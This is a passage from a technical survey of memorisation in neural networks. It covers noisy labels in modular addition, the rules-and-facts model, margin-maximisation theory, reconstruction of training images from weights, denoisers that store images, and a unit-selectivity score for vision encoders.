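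That last comparison suggests why sorting works less well. The neurons outside the rule group must have carried usable parts of the rule, or discarding them before filtering would have done no harm. The neurons inside it evidently carried some of the fit to the wrong labels, since filtering them helped. Sorting keeps or deletes whole neurons, so it can't separate the two parts. Deletion also leaves fewer neurons to average out the unwanted terms, which matters when each neuron is as unreliable as Swaroop's calculation indicates. The memory group is only a set of neurons large enough to fit the chosen share of wrong labels, not a list of all the neurons that help to fit them, so its lack of overlap with the rule group isn't evidence of a clean division.

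Doshi and colleagues had earlier found a much cleaner division. They trained 500 neurons with squared activations on half of the table for $P=97$, with 35% of the training labels wrong and no weight decay. The network generalised almost perfectly and also fitted the wrong labels. Its neurons fell into two clusters, one with high IPR and one with low IPR. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons starting from the lowest IPR, accuracy on the wrong labels fell while test accuracy stayed high. When they deleted neurons starting from the highest IPR, test accuracy fell and the network continued to fit the wrong labels. With enough weight decay, nearly all the neurons became periodic, and the network gave the true answers even for the mislabelled training pairs.

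The two studies differ in several ways. Doshi and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps with the squared loss, while Liu and Lu trained for 200,000 steps with cross-entropy (the logistic loss for many classes). The activation function may matter most. Liu and Lu suggest that symmetry limits how squared neurons can store wrong labels without damaging the rule, while ReLU neurons can store them asymmetrically alongside it. Neither study isolates the cause, but whether rule and memory occupy separate neurons depends on the network and its training, not on the task alone. Results from experiments that delete units from image networks may depend on them too.

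### Which labels the network fits first

Most research on wrong labels finds that networks learn patterns first and memorise later. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) summarises the usual explanation: correctly labelled examples of a class push the weights in similar directions, while the pushes from wrong labels are inconsistent and largely cancel.

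Liu and Lu found the opposite order at the very start of training, with accuracy on the wrong labels rising slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. This happened in narrow and wide networks and with several versions of gradient descent. The gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

They explain this through the gradients. Let $L_c$ and $L_n$ be the total losses on the correctly and wrongly labelled examples, and $N_c$ and $N_n$ the numbers of such examples. One small step on the whole training set lowers the loss per example in proportion to

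$$s_c=\frac{\nabla L_c\cdot(\nabla L_c+\nabla L_n)}{N_c},\qquad s_n=\frac{\nabla L_n\cdot(\nabla L_c+\nabla L_n)}{N_n}.$$

At the start, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both quantities were positive. Liu and Lu argue that $s_n$ is larger because the wrongly labelled group is smaller. This explanation is incomplete, because a smaller group usually has a smaller gradient. If the examples' gradients all had the same length and were at right angles to one another, the group sizes would cancel out and $s_c$ would equal $s_n$.

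Wang and colleagues later traced the difference to examples that share both an input number and a label. Such examples help each other most, because they activate similar neurons and raise the same output. Under the addition rule, no two examples share both, since sums such as $3+5$ and $3+9$ have different answers. Random labels, however, sometimes coincide. If the training set is the whole table, a wrongly labelled example shares a number and a label with about two others on average. A correctly labelled example can share both only with wrongly labelled ones, so when 10% of the labels are wrong, it has about 0.2 such matches on average.

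To test this, they replaced the random labels with labels from a different table in which, as in addition, every answer appears exactly once in each row and column. Wrongly labelled pairs then never coincide with one another, and the theory predicts that the smaller group should improve faster. As predicted, the loss fell first on the wrong labels when they made up less than half of the training set, and on the correct labels when the wrong ones made up more than half.

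Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST, but those figures don't show any memorisation. After one step with 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. After two steps, the figures were 6.47% and 46.29%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, a network that has memorised nothing and gives the true digit with probability $p$ should match a wrong label by chance with probability about $(1-p)/9$. That gives 10.8% after one step and 6.0% after two, close to what Liu and Lu observed. The wrong labels led early only because the network began by doing worse than chance on the true digits. In modular addition, chance matches would account for less than 1% of the wrong labels, so the effect there is real.

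The findings from images and from arithmetic are compatible because the set-ups differ. Photographs of a class resemble one another, so their gradients reinforce each other from the first step, while correctly labelled pairs with the same sum share no number in the same position. Arpit and colleagues also trained on small batches, so each wrong label affected only occasional updates. Liu and Lu used the whole training set at every step, so every update pushed the network towards every wrong label. They expect the early lead of the wrong labels to weaken or disappear with small batches. That lead is also small and brief, whereas on images the network learns the pattern before the wrong labels for long enough to make early stopping useful.

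### When one network can both store facts and apply a rule

Liu and Lu's networks contained the rule, but fitting the wrong labels often spoiled their answers to new pairs. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) work out when a network's output can both follow a rule on new inputs and reproduce the exceptions it was trained on. They treat the exceptions as facts worth remembering, like "went", the irregular past tense of "go".

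Each of the $n$ inputs $x$ is a list of $d$ Gaussian random numbers. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, its label follows the *rule*, which is the sign of $w_\star\cdot x$ for a fixed hidden vector $w_\star$. Otherwise the example is a *fact*, and its label is chosen by a coin toss. The *memorisation error* is the share of facts in the training set that the network gets wrong, and the *generalisation error* is the probability that it breaks the rule on a new input. The training data are the same as in an ordinary label-noise problem with a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the labels flipped, and only the memorisation error is new.

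A linear classifier can't make both errors small. If it recovered $w_\star$ exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong. Farné and colleagues compare it with kernel regression, which is equivalent to training only the output weights of an infinitely wide two-layer network. The random input weights stay fixed, so no neuron specialises, as in the lazy regime. When $n$ and $d$ are large and of similar size, both errors depend on the strength $\lambda$ of a penalty on large weights and on two numbers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$, which measure the linear part of the activation function and the rest of it.

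In many dimensions, two random inputs are nearly at right angles, so a new input hardly activates the non-linear part of what the network has stored about the training inputs. The network therefore responds to new inputs almost linearly, which suits the rule. At a training input, the non-linear part adds an adjustable amount that can correct the label there without affecting other points, much as the noise patches did in the last section. If $\mu_\star$ isn't zero, the network recalls every fact as $\lambda$ tends to zero.

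With the squared loss, predictions on new inputs depend on $\lambda$ and $\mu_\star$ only through the sum $\lambda+\mu_\star^2$, so the non-linear part acts as a built-in penalty. Farné and colleagues show that the generalisation error is lowest when

$$\lambda+\mu_\star^2=\mu_1^2\Big(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\Big).$$

If $\mu_\star^2$ alone equals the right-hand side, the network needs no further penalty and recalls every fact while generalising as well as this method can. If $\mu_\star^2$ is smaller, the best generalisation requires a positive $\lambda$, which makes the network forget some facts. If $\mu_\star^2$ is larger, the network still recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

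When 10% of the labels are facts, the ideal ratio $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ is about 0.94. For ReLU the ratio is 0.36, and the ideal is at least 0.57 for every $\varepsilon$, so a ReLU network of this kind can't achieve both optima at once. At the ideal ratio, with $n/d\approx2.2$, the generalisation error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The gap widens with more data, because the kernel method's error falls like $(n/d)^{-1/2}$ and the best possible error like $(n/d)^{-1}$. It is an open question whether a network with trained input weights could match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

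Farné and colleagues tested trained input weights on photographs. The rule was to separate cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars, out of 6,144 training images. They trained convolutional networks, froze everything except the final layer, and refitted that layer with different penalties. With random, untrained features, the network got many of the car labels wrong at the penalty that gave the best test accuracy. With features from a trained four-layer network, it got every car label right at the penalty that gave the best test accuracy. This task was easier than arithmetic in one respect, because the test images were all cats and dogs, so the network could store the car labels without changing its test answers. In modular addition, the wrongly labelled pairs use the same numbers as the correctly labelled ones.

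## Training examples in a neuron's weights

Gradient descent makes a neuron's input weights a weighted sum of training inputs, added to the random starting weights. This is true whether the neuron follows a rule or fits wrong labels. For classifiers trained long past zero training error, a theorem describes which inputs remain in each neuron's weights and in what proportions. Researchers have used this theorem to recover training images from a network's weights.

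### Where the weights end up after long training

If we double all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network, its output quadruples everywhere and its predicted classes stay the same. Under the logistic loss, the weights keep growing during training, so only their direction can converge. Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the weights. The *margin* of example $i$ is $y_ih(x_i)$, which is positive if the network classifies the example correctly. The network's *normalised margin* is the smallest margin of any training example, divided by $\|\theta\|^2$.

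Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow after the average loss has fallen below $\log 2/n$, which guarantees that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. They also proved that any direction in which $\theta$ can settle satisfies the first-order conditions of the problem

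$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_ih(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Their proof left open whether $\theta$ could keep moving among several such directions forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) ruled this out in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*. Both results also cover deep ReLU networks, but not those with most kinds of bias or with connections that skip a layer.

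The first-order conditions are known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They require numbers $\lambda_i\ge 0$ such that

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta h(x_i),\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{ unless } y_ih(x_i)=1 .$$

A rough argument shows where the first condition comes from. Gradient flow moves $\theta$ along $\sum_i e_iy_i\nabla_\theta h(x_i)$, where $e_i=1/(1+e^{y_ih(x_i)})$ is the error at example $i$. If the direction of $\theta$ converges, this movement must eventually point along $\theta$, or $\theta$ would keep turning. So $\theta$ is a multiple of that sum, with $\lambda_i$ proportional to the error.

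For a single neuron, the gradient with respect to $w_j$ is $a_jx_i$ if the neuron is active on $x_i$ and zero if it is not. The condition therefore becomes

$$w_j=a_j\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot x_i>0}\lambda_i\,y_i\,x_i,\qquad a_j=\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot x_i>0}\lambda_i\,y_i\,(w_j\cdot x_i).$$

A point on the neuron's boundary, where $w_j\cdot x_i=0$, can enter the first sum with any fraction of its $\lambda_i$. Each training point has a single $\lambda_i$ shared by all neurons, so two neurons with the same active set have weight vectors along the same line.

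Only points with the smallest margin have a non-zero $\lambda_i$, because the errors of the others become negligible relative to theirs as the weights grow. If one point has an output of 10 and another 11, the second point's error is 37% of the first's. Once the weights have grown enough to make the outputs 100 and 110, that figure is about 0.005%. If we deleted a point with $\lambda_i=0$ from the training set, the same weights would still satisfy the conditions, although a new training run might end up elsewhere.

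In practice, training stops very far from this limit. Lyu and Li show that $\|\theta\|^2$ and the outputs grow only logarithmically with training time. In their experiment with a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes over the data. The weights of real networks therefore also contain points whose margins are somewhat above the minimum.

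### Reading off a neuron's contents

When the inputs are orthonormal, taking the dot product of $w_j$ with a training point removes all the other points from the sum. On every point where the neuron is active,

$$w_j\cdot x_i=\lambda_i\,y_i\,a_j ,$$

and on every other training point, $w_j\cdot x_i=0$. Since the left side is positive on active points, a neuron contains only points whose labels match the sign of its output weight. Every training point has a positive $\lambda_i$, because otherwise no neuron would be active on it and the output there would be zero.

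Substituting this into the condition for $a_j$ shows that the squares of the $\lambda_i$ in each neuron sum to 1. Suppose there are four orthonormal inputs, all labelled $+1$. A single neuron can fit them with $\lambda_i=\tfrac12$, $a=\sqrt2$ and $w=(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)/\sqrt2$. Four neurons can also fit them with $\lambda_i=1$, $a_j=1$ and $w_j=x_j$, so that each neuron is a copy of one training point. Both networks satisfy the KKT conditions, even though $\|\theta\|^2$ is 4 for the first and 8 for the second. Gradient flow ends at the second if each neuron starts active on a different single point. Lyu and Li point out that a KKT point need not have the largest possible margin, and here the margin is smaller when each point has its own neuron.

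Two neurons that are active on the same point can also both store it in their weights. If neuron A is active on points 1 and 2, and neuron B on points 2 and 3, the conditions give $\lambda_1=\lambda_3\approx0.89$ and $\lambda_2\approx0.45$. Both neurons contain point 2, at half the strength of their other point. In regression from tiny initial weights, once one neuron fits a shared point, the other stops growing in that point's direction. With the logistic loss, the error at a fitted point never reaches zero, so every neuron active on the point keeps adding it to its weights.

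If the inputs overlap, $w_j\cdot x_i$ mixes the contributions of several points. We can then recover the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations, but only if we have the training inputs and they are linearly independent.

### All the data in the weights, and a straight boundary

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, worked out the KKT conditions for nearly orthogonal inputs. Their network uses leaky ReLU neurons, which output $z$ when $z=w_j\cdot x$ is positive and $\gamma z$ when it is negative, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The output weights are fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. The theorem requires

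$$R_{\min}^2\ \ge\ \frac{3}{\gamma^3}\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{R_{\min}^2}\;n\,\max_{i\ne k}|x_i\cdot x_k| ,$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest inputs. Gaussian inputs satisfy this when $d$ is at least of order $n^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. The labels can be anything.

Frei and colleagues prove that every training point then has the same margin and a positive $\lambda_i$, between $1/(2R_{\max}^2)$ and $3/(2\gamma^2R_{\min}^2)$. If all the inputs have the same length and $\gamma=0.5$, no point counts more than 12 times as much as another. All the positive neurons have identical weights,

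$$v=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big(\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\lambda_ix_i-\gamma\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\lambda_ix_i\Big),$$

and all the negative ones share a vector $u$ with the roles of the classes exchanged. Gradient flow reaches this solution from any starting weights.

Every neuron's weights contain every training example, but the boundary between the predicted classes is still a hyperplane. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the numbers of positive and negative neurons, and let $z=(m_1v-m_2u)/\sqrt m$. If an input $x$ is on the active side of both $v$ and $u$, the output is $z\cdot x$. If it is on the inactive side of both, the output is $\gamma z\cdot x$. If it is on the active side of only one, the positive and negative neurons' contributions to the output have the same sign, which is also the sign of $z\cdot x$. The output therefore always has the same sign as $z\cdot x$, so the boundary is the hyperplane $z\cdot x=0$.

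However, a simple boundary isn't evidence of a rule, because the theorem also applies to random labels. A hyperplane can separate these because there are more dimensions than points.

The result depends on the leak. A leaky ReLU neuron that is inactive on a point still receives a fraction $\gamma$ of that point's gradient, so every neuron learns from every point, whereas an inactive ordinary ReLU neuron receives no gradient. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, compared the two using the *stable rank*, a measure of how many directions the weights effectively occupy. For neurons with the same output sign, the stable rank tends to 1 with leaky ReLU and to about 2 with ReLU on exactly orthogonal inputs. In both cases, all the training points approach the same normalised margin.

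The value of 2 arises because each ReLU neuron stores a random half of the points of its sign. If it stores these points at equal strength, half of the total squared weight lies along the sum of all points of that sign, which neurons of that sign have in common. The other half depends on which points each neuron stores.

Frei and colleagues also measured the stable rank in networks of 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are far from orthogonal to one another. With TensorFlow's default starting weights, the stable rank never fell below 74. With smaller starting weights, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. This fits the idea that networks learn shared directions first and individual examples later, although the measurement doesn't show what the additional directions contain.

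*Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent* (Hashimoto, 2025) extends the leaky ReLU result to ordinary gradient descent and to inputs that share a strong signal, $x=y\mu+\text{noise}$. The boundary is again linear. If the noise has unit variance in each of $d$ dimensions and $d$ is large enough compared with $n$, the error on new data is small when $n\|\mu\|^4$ is much larger than $d$. The signal-and-noise patch models involve the same comparison. The neurons contain all the examples whether or not the network predicts well, and how well it predicts depends on how strongly the shared signal adds up across the examples.

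Combining many points in one neuron also makes ordinary ReLU networks less robust to small changes in their inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, consider nearly orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt d$. They construct a network with one neuron per example, whose weights are a multiple of that example and whose bias keeps it inactive on all the others. Changing this network's prediction at a training point requires moving the point by a distance of order $\sqrt d$. But in every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a single much smaller perturbation, a multiple of $\sum_iy_ix_i$, changes the prediction at every positive point when subtracted and at every negative point when added.

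The perturbation works because it changes the contributions of all the stored points at once. When the $n$ examples are split in fixed proportions between the classes, the perturbation only needs a length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. So when the examples are nearly orthogonal, long training doesn't produce a network with one dedicated neuron per example, even though such a network would be more robust.

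### Recovering training images from the weights

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used the KKT conditions in reverse. They treated the trained weights as known and searched for inputs $x_i$ and coefficients $\lambda_i$ that satisfy the equations, by minimising

$$\Big\|\theta-\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta h(x_i)\Big\|^2$$

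plus penalties for negative $\lambda_i$ and for pixel values outside the valid range. They used twice as many candidate inputs as there were training images and gave half of them each label, so the search didn't need to know how many images each class had.

Haim and colleagues' main networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons each. One learned to separate animals from vehicles on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and another to separate odd from even digits on 500 MNIST images. They trained each network for a million passes over the data, starting from very small first-layer weights. Both networks classified all their training images correctly, and accuracy on test images was 77.6% for CIFAR-10 and 88.0% for MNIST. The researchers then ran the search 100 times with different settings and recovered dozens of training images from each network, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable.

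The good reconstructions were of images on or near the margin, as the theory predicts. Haim and colleagues recovered some training images from all the networks trained on between 50 and 1,000 images, but reconstruction became harder as the number grew. Reconstruction also worked after training in small batches, and after only 10,000 passes. With standard starting weights, they show results only for 10 and 50 images, and these reconstructions were poorer. They found convolutional networks harder to handle and left them for future work.

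When Haim and colleagues displayed the input weights of all 1,000 first-layer neurons as pictures, no more than three or four resembled a training image. We would expect this from the formula for $w_j$, since the weights of a neuron that is active on hundreds of images are a blend of those images. The search succeeds by using all the neurons together, each of which contains a different blend. It can therefore recover an image even if no neuron is dedicated to it.

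The 100 runs produced 100,000 candidates per network, and Haim and colleagues compared these with the real training images to pick out and average the best ones. This makes the results look better than an attacker could achieve, because someone without those images would need another way to tell which candidates were genuine.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to networks with more than two classes and to training sets of 5,000 images, and uses ordinary weight decay instead of very small starting weights. In the lazy regime, the weights change only slightly during training, and that change holds the information about the training inputs, so an attack also needs the starting weights. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) compares its results with such an attack. *Efficient Techniques for Data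 Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) finds that reconstructions of 100 data points improve as the network gets wider. But *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that reconstruction attacks of this type had been limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple, fully connected networks. It uses the KKT conditions for the easier task of picking out the training examples from a given pool of candidates.

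### When the equations have many solutions

Haim and colleagues suggested that the weights should determine the data because there are usually more equations, one for each weight, than unknowns. Their CIFAR-10 network had about 4.1 million weights, and the search had about 3.1 million unknowns. They acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and that they couldn't fully explain why the search finds real images.

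*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that the solution is far from unique. If two training points have the same label and activate exactly the same neurons, they enter every neuron's weights only through $\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2$, so we can replace them with their weighted average without changing any weight. We can also split one point into two, one on either side of it, as long as both new points keep its label and activate the same neurons.

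If the training inputs don't span the whole space, the false points can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. Let $\nu$ be a direction at right angles to all the inputs. In a two-layer network that satisfies the KKT conditions exactly, every $w_j$ is a linear combination of the inputs, so $w_j\cdot\nu=0$. Moving a point along $\nu$ doesn't change its active neurons or the network's output, so the false points still have the correct margin. For any 500 images with 3,072 pixel values each, there are many such directions.

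In practice, knowledge of the data, such as the range of pixel values, rules out most false solutions. Refael and colleagues tested this with 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, starting the search from spheres of different radii. All the runs ended with nearly the same objective value, between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting radius moved away from the true one. Bad reconstructions can therefore score as well as good ones. The runs don't show that bad reconstructions can solve the equations exactly, because the objective values are well above zero.

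They also shifted every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images by a constant before training, and left out the penalty on pixel values. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions only vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5, the attack failed. Many reconstructions looked like averages of several images, as expected from the merging argument.

Refael and colleagues conclude that networks trained for longer are less susceptible to the attack, because the closer a network is to a KKT point, the further its points can be split. Haim and colleagues had reported that longer training improved their reconstructions. The claims are compatible if the attacker knows the range of the data, since that knowledge excludes the distant solutions while longer training makes the equations more accurate. They disagree mostly about what an attacker can learn from the weights alone. Refael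 and colleagues also acknowledge that a secret shift is not a proven defence, because an attacker might be able to infer the range from the network.

Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) prove in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* that some trained networks leak their training data. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, a two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point has the same absolute output at every training point, whatever the labels. At a new point from the same distribution, the output is much closer to zero, because it is a weighted sum of small dot products with the stored inputs. Anyone who can query the network can therefore tell with high probability whether a given point was in the training set, without seeing the weights. For one-dimensional inputs, under further conditions, they also give a way to produce a list of points in which at least a fixed fraction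 are real training points.

### Neurons that hold whole images

In a classifier, one neuron can fit many images because they all need the same output. A denoiser, the central part of a diffusion model, has to return a different image for each training example, so it is harder for examples to share a neuron. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

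Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analyse a denoiser with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x),$$

where each $a_j$ is now a list of $d$ numbers, like an image. Whenever neuron $j$ is active, it adds some multiple of the same image $a_j$ to the output. Training minimises

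$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\,\big\|f(x_i+\sigma\epsilon)-x_i\big\|^2+\tau\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\|w_j\|^2+\|a_j\|^2\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ is its size and $\tau$ is the strength of the weight decay.

The general theorem assumes that the training data form tight clusters whose means are more than 90° apart. The loss then has a local minimum at which $a_j=w_j$ and each cluster has its own block of neurons. The neurons in a block span the cluster's leading directions, those that account for most of its squared length, up to a small correction that vanishes as the noise becomes small compared with the separation between clusters.

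The first special case has at least as many neurons as training samples, with every sample treated as a cluster of its own. If every pair of samples has a negative dot product and $n\tau$ is less than the smallest $\|x_i\|^2$, there is a local minimum at which

$$w_i=a_i=r_ix_i\ \text{ for } i\le n,\qquad r_i=\sqrt{\frac{\|x_i\|^2-n\tau}{\|x_i\|^4+\sigma^2\|x_i\|^2}},$$

and the remaining neurons are zero. Each of the $n$ neurons is a scaled copy of one training sample. Given a noisy version of $x_i$, only neuron $i$ responds strongly, and it returns a multiple of $x_i$. With no weight decay, $\|x_i\|=10$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the average output is 99.96% of the clean sample. The only noise left is the part that lies along $x_i$, so the error stays below $\sigma^2$ however many pixels there are. Returning the noisy image unchanged would give an error of $\sigma^2d$.

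The second case has far fewer neurons than samples, drawn from a few well-separated Gaussian clusters with little spread. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of samples in cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ its mean and $\Sigma_k$ its covariance. If $W_k$ is the matrix whose columns are the $m_k$ neurons for that cluster, then with enough data there is a local minimum at which

$$W_kW_k^\top\approx\Big[\big(S_k-\tfrac{\tau}{\rho_k}I\big)\big(S_k+\sigma^2I\big)^{-1}\Big]_{\text{rank } m_k},\qquad S_k=\mu_k\mu_k^\top+\Sigma_k .$$

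The subscript means that only the $m_k$ largest directions are kept. Without weight decay, the denoiser multiplies a direction in which the cluster has mean square $s$ by $s/(s+\sigma^2)$. It therefore preserves directions in which the samples have a lot in common or vary a lot, and suppresses those where noise dominates. These weights depend on the mean and covariance of the cluster and hardly at all on any one sample. The bound on the error for new samples includes a term proportional to $m_k/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of samples in the cluster, and another for the variation that the block has too few neurons to represent.

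Both results show that such local minima exist, but not that training reaches them. Other minima are possible, since splitting a stored sample among several neurons can give the same function. The assumption in the first case is also restrictive, because at most $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can all have negative dot products with one another. Raw photographs never do, because their pixel values aren't negative. Zhang and colleagues regard the separation assumption mainly as a way to simplify the proof.

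Zhang and colleagues' experiment with photographs of celebrities' faces supports this view. They trained the denoiser with $\sigma=0.2$ and displayed its input weights as images. With five training faces, the weights were recognisable copies of those faces, but with 10,000 they showed general facial patterns. The same contrast appeared at noise levels up to $\sigma=5$. When used to generate images, denoisers trained on five faces reproduced those faces, while denoisers trained on 10,000 produced new ones. Five and 10,000 are extreme cases, so the comparison doesn't show how many training faces it takes for the weights to change from copies to shared patterns.

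A single network can also do both when some samples occur many times in otherwise varied data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for such data, there is a local minimum at which individual neurons store the repeated samples while the others learn the statistics of the remaining clusters. A small network trained on data with duplicates developed both kinds of neuron. The repeated samples would have low leave-one-out scores, like the near-duplicate news articles in the language-model experiment, even though individual neurons hold copies of them.

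## Measuring whether a unit in a deep network is tied to one example

In a denoiser with one hidden layer, displaying a neuron's weights as an image can show that it stores a particular face. This doesn't work for most units of a deep network, because they take their input from other units rather than from pixels. Researchers instead measure what a unit does, and two properties matter. A unit is *selective* if it responds mainly to one example. It is *necessary* if the network gets that example wrong when the unit is removed. A selective unit can be unnecessary if later layers don't use its response, and a unit that is necessary for one image can be equally necessary for a thousand others. Both properties differ from leave-one-out memorisation, which depends on how the network would treat the example if it had never trained on it.

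### A score for selectivity

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, proposed a score called UnitMem. For a unit $u$ and an image $x$, let $\mu_u(x)$ be the unit's average activation over several randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the image. (For a channel of a convolutional network, the activation is itself an average over all positions in the image.) Take a sample of training images, and let $\mu_{\max}$ be the highest of these averages and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ the mean over all the other images. Then

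$$\text{UnitMem}(u)=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

If a unit has an activation of 9 on one image and a mean of 1 on the rest, its score is $(9-1)/(9+1)=0.8$. A unit that responds equally to every image scores 0, and a unit that is active on only one image scores 1. The score depends only on the ratio of the two activations, so a score of 0.5 means the top image activates the unit three times as strongly as the others do on average, and a score of 0.9 means nineteen times as strongly.

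Most of the networks were self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled images to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and, in some methods, different outputs for different images. In one test with 1,000 photographs, the units in the last of eight convolutional layers scored 0.41 on average, and the highest scored 0.91. A typical unit's top image therefore activated it about 2.4 times as strongly as the other images did, compared with about 20 times for the most selective unit. High-scoring units occurred in every layer, including the first.

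Wang and colleagues tested the score by trying to induce memorization. They took an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, picked its highest-scoring unit and an inactive one, and continued training on a single image from the test set. After 1,000 passes, the first unit's reported value had risen from 0.754 to 0.826, and the inactive unit's from 0 to 0.011. With 300 copies of one image per batch, the values rose to 0.862 and 0.081.

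The changes are in the right direction, but the result for the inactive unit is weak. If an inactive unit starts responding to only one image, its score should rise to nearly 1. A score of 0.011 means that the image activated the unit only about 2% more strongly than the average image did. Wang and colleagues call these values UnitMem scores in one place and maximum activations in another. If they are activations, they don't measure how selective the unit became.

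### Would images the network never saw score as high?

A high score isn't by itself evidence of memorisation, because some image always produces a unit's highest activation, whether or not the network trained on it. Suppose a ReLU unit has random weights and its input before the ReLU follows a standard Gaussian distribution across images. Its mean activation is then about 0.4, and the highest of 1,000 activations is typically about 3.2, which gives a score of about 0.78 without any training. Real channels should vary less, because their activations are averages over positions and altered copies, and most do score lower.

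The obvious control is to compute the same score on images left out of training. If a unit scores 0.8 on both the training images and an equal number of unseen ones, it is detecting a type of image rather than memorising specific training examples. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, but several of their other results are relevant to the question.

The fine-tuning test used an image from the test set, chosen because it activated the top unit most strongly. If the starting value of 0.754 is a score, it apparently came from an image that the encoder had never trained on.

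Sample size did not significantly affect the scores, and one sample had only 100 images from CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. A sample that small would almost always miss the one image a unit was tied to, so the unit should score lower on it than on a large sample. By contrast, the expected score for the random ReLU unit above rises only from about 0.74 with 100 images to 0.81 with 10,000.

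The high scores in the first layer, which reached 0.85 in the test with 1,000 photographs, are also hard to explain as memorisation. Each first-layer channel in the eight-layer network has only 28 parameters and processes patches of three by three pixels. It can detect an edge or a colour, and its average activation is highest on the image with the most of that edge or colour. An unseen image with as much of it would activate the channel just as strongly.

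Wang and colleagues tested whether high-scoring units merely detect a common feature, such as wheels. They computed the scores on a mix of classes, then on trucks, planes and cars, and finally on cars alone. If the units detected wheels, their scores should have fallen sharply once nearly every image had wheels. The last layer's average score was 0.41 on the mix, 0.39 on the three vehicle classes and 0.40 on cars alone, and the highest score stayed above 0.86. This rules out wheels as the explanation for most high scores. The units could still be detecting a rarer feature, such as an unusual colour or camera angle, that a few unseen images would share.

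The best evidence that the score is related to memorisation is a comparison with a leave-one-out measure for encoders. This measures how much closer together encoders place two altered copies of an image if they were trained on that image than if they weren't. Only 15 different images produced the highest activations of the 26 most selective units in the last layer. These images had high leave-one-out scores, and the one with the highest score was the top image for five units. However, an atypical image is more likely to be memorised and also more likely to produce extreme activations, even in a network that wasn't trained on it. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that the selective units store what the network memorised.

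Training with differential privacy offers another partial check. It caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, which limits how much any one image can affect the weights. As Wang and colleagues strengthened the protection, the average UnitMem score fell, but some units still scored high at the strictest setting. The guarantee at that setting is loose, since one image may still change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000, so the remaining high scores could come from memorisation or from units that are selective for other reasons.

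### What the selective units do for new images

If a unit stored only one training image, removing the unit should barely change the network's accuracy on new images. Wang and colleagues removed units from an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 and other datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and measured its accuracy on new images.

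| Units removed from each layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 78.2% |
| 10% with the highest scores | 53.0% | 63.8% |
| 10% at random | 58.1% | 67.0% |
| 10% with the lowest scores | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| 20% with the highest scores | 48.3% | 55.9% |
| 20% at random | 51.3% | 58.0% |
| 20% with the lowest scores | 54.8% | 62.6% |

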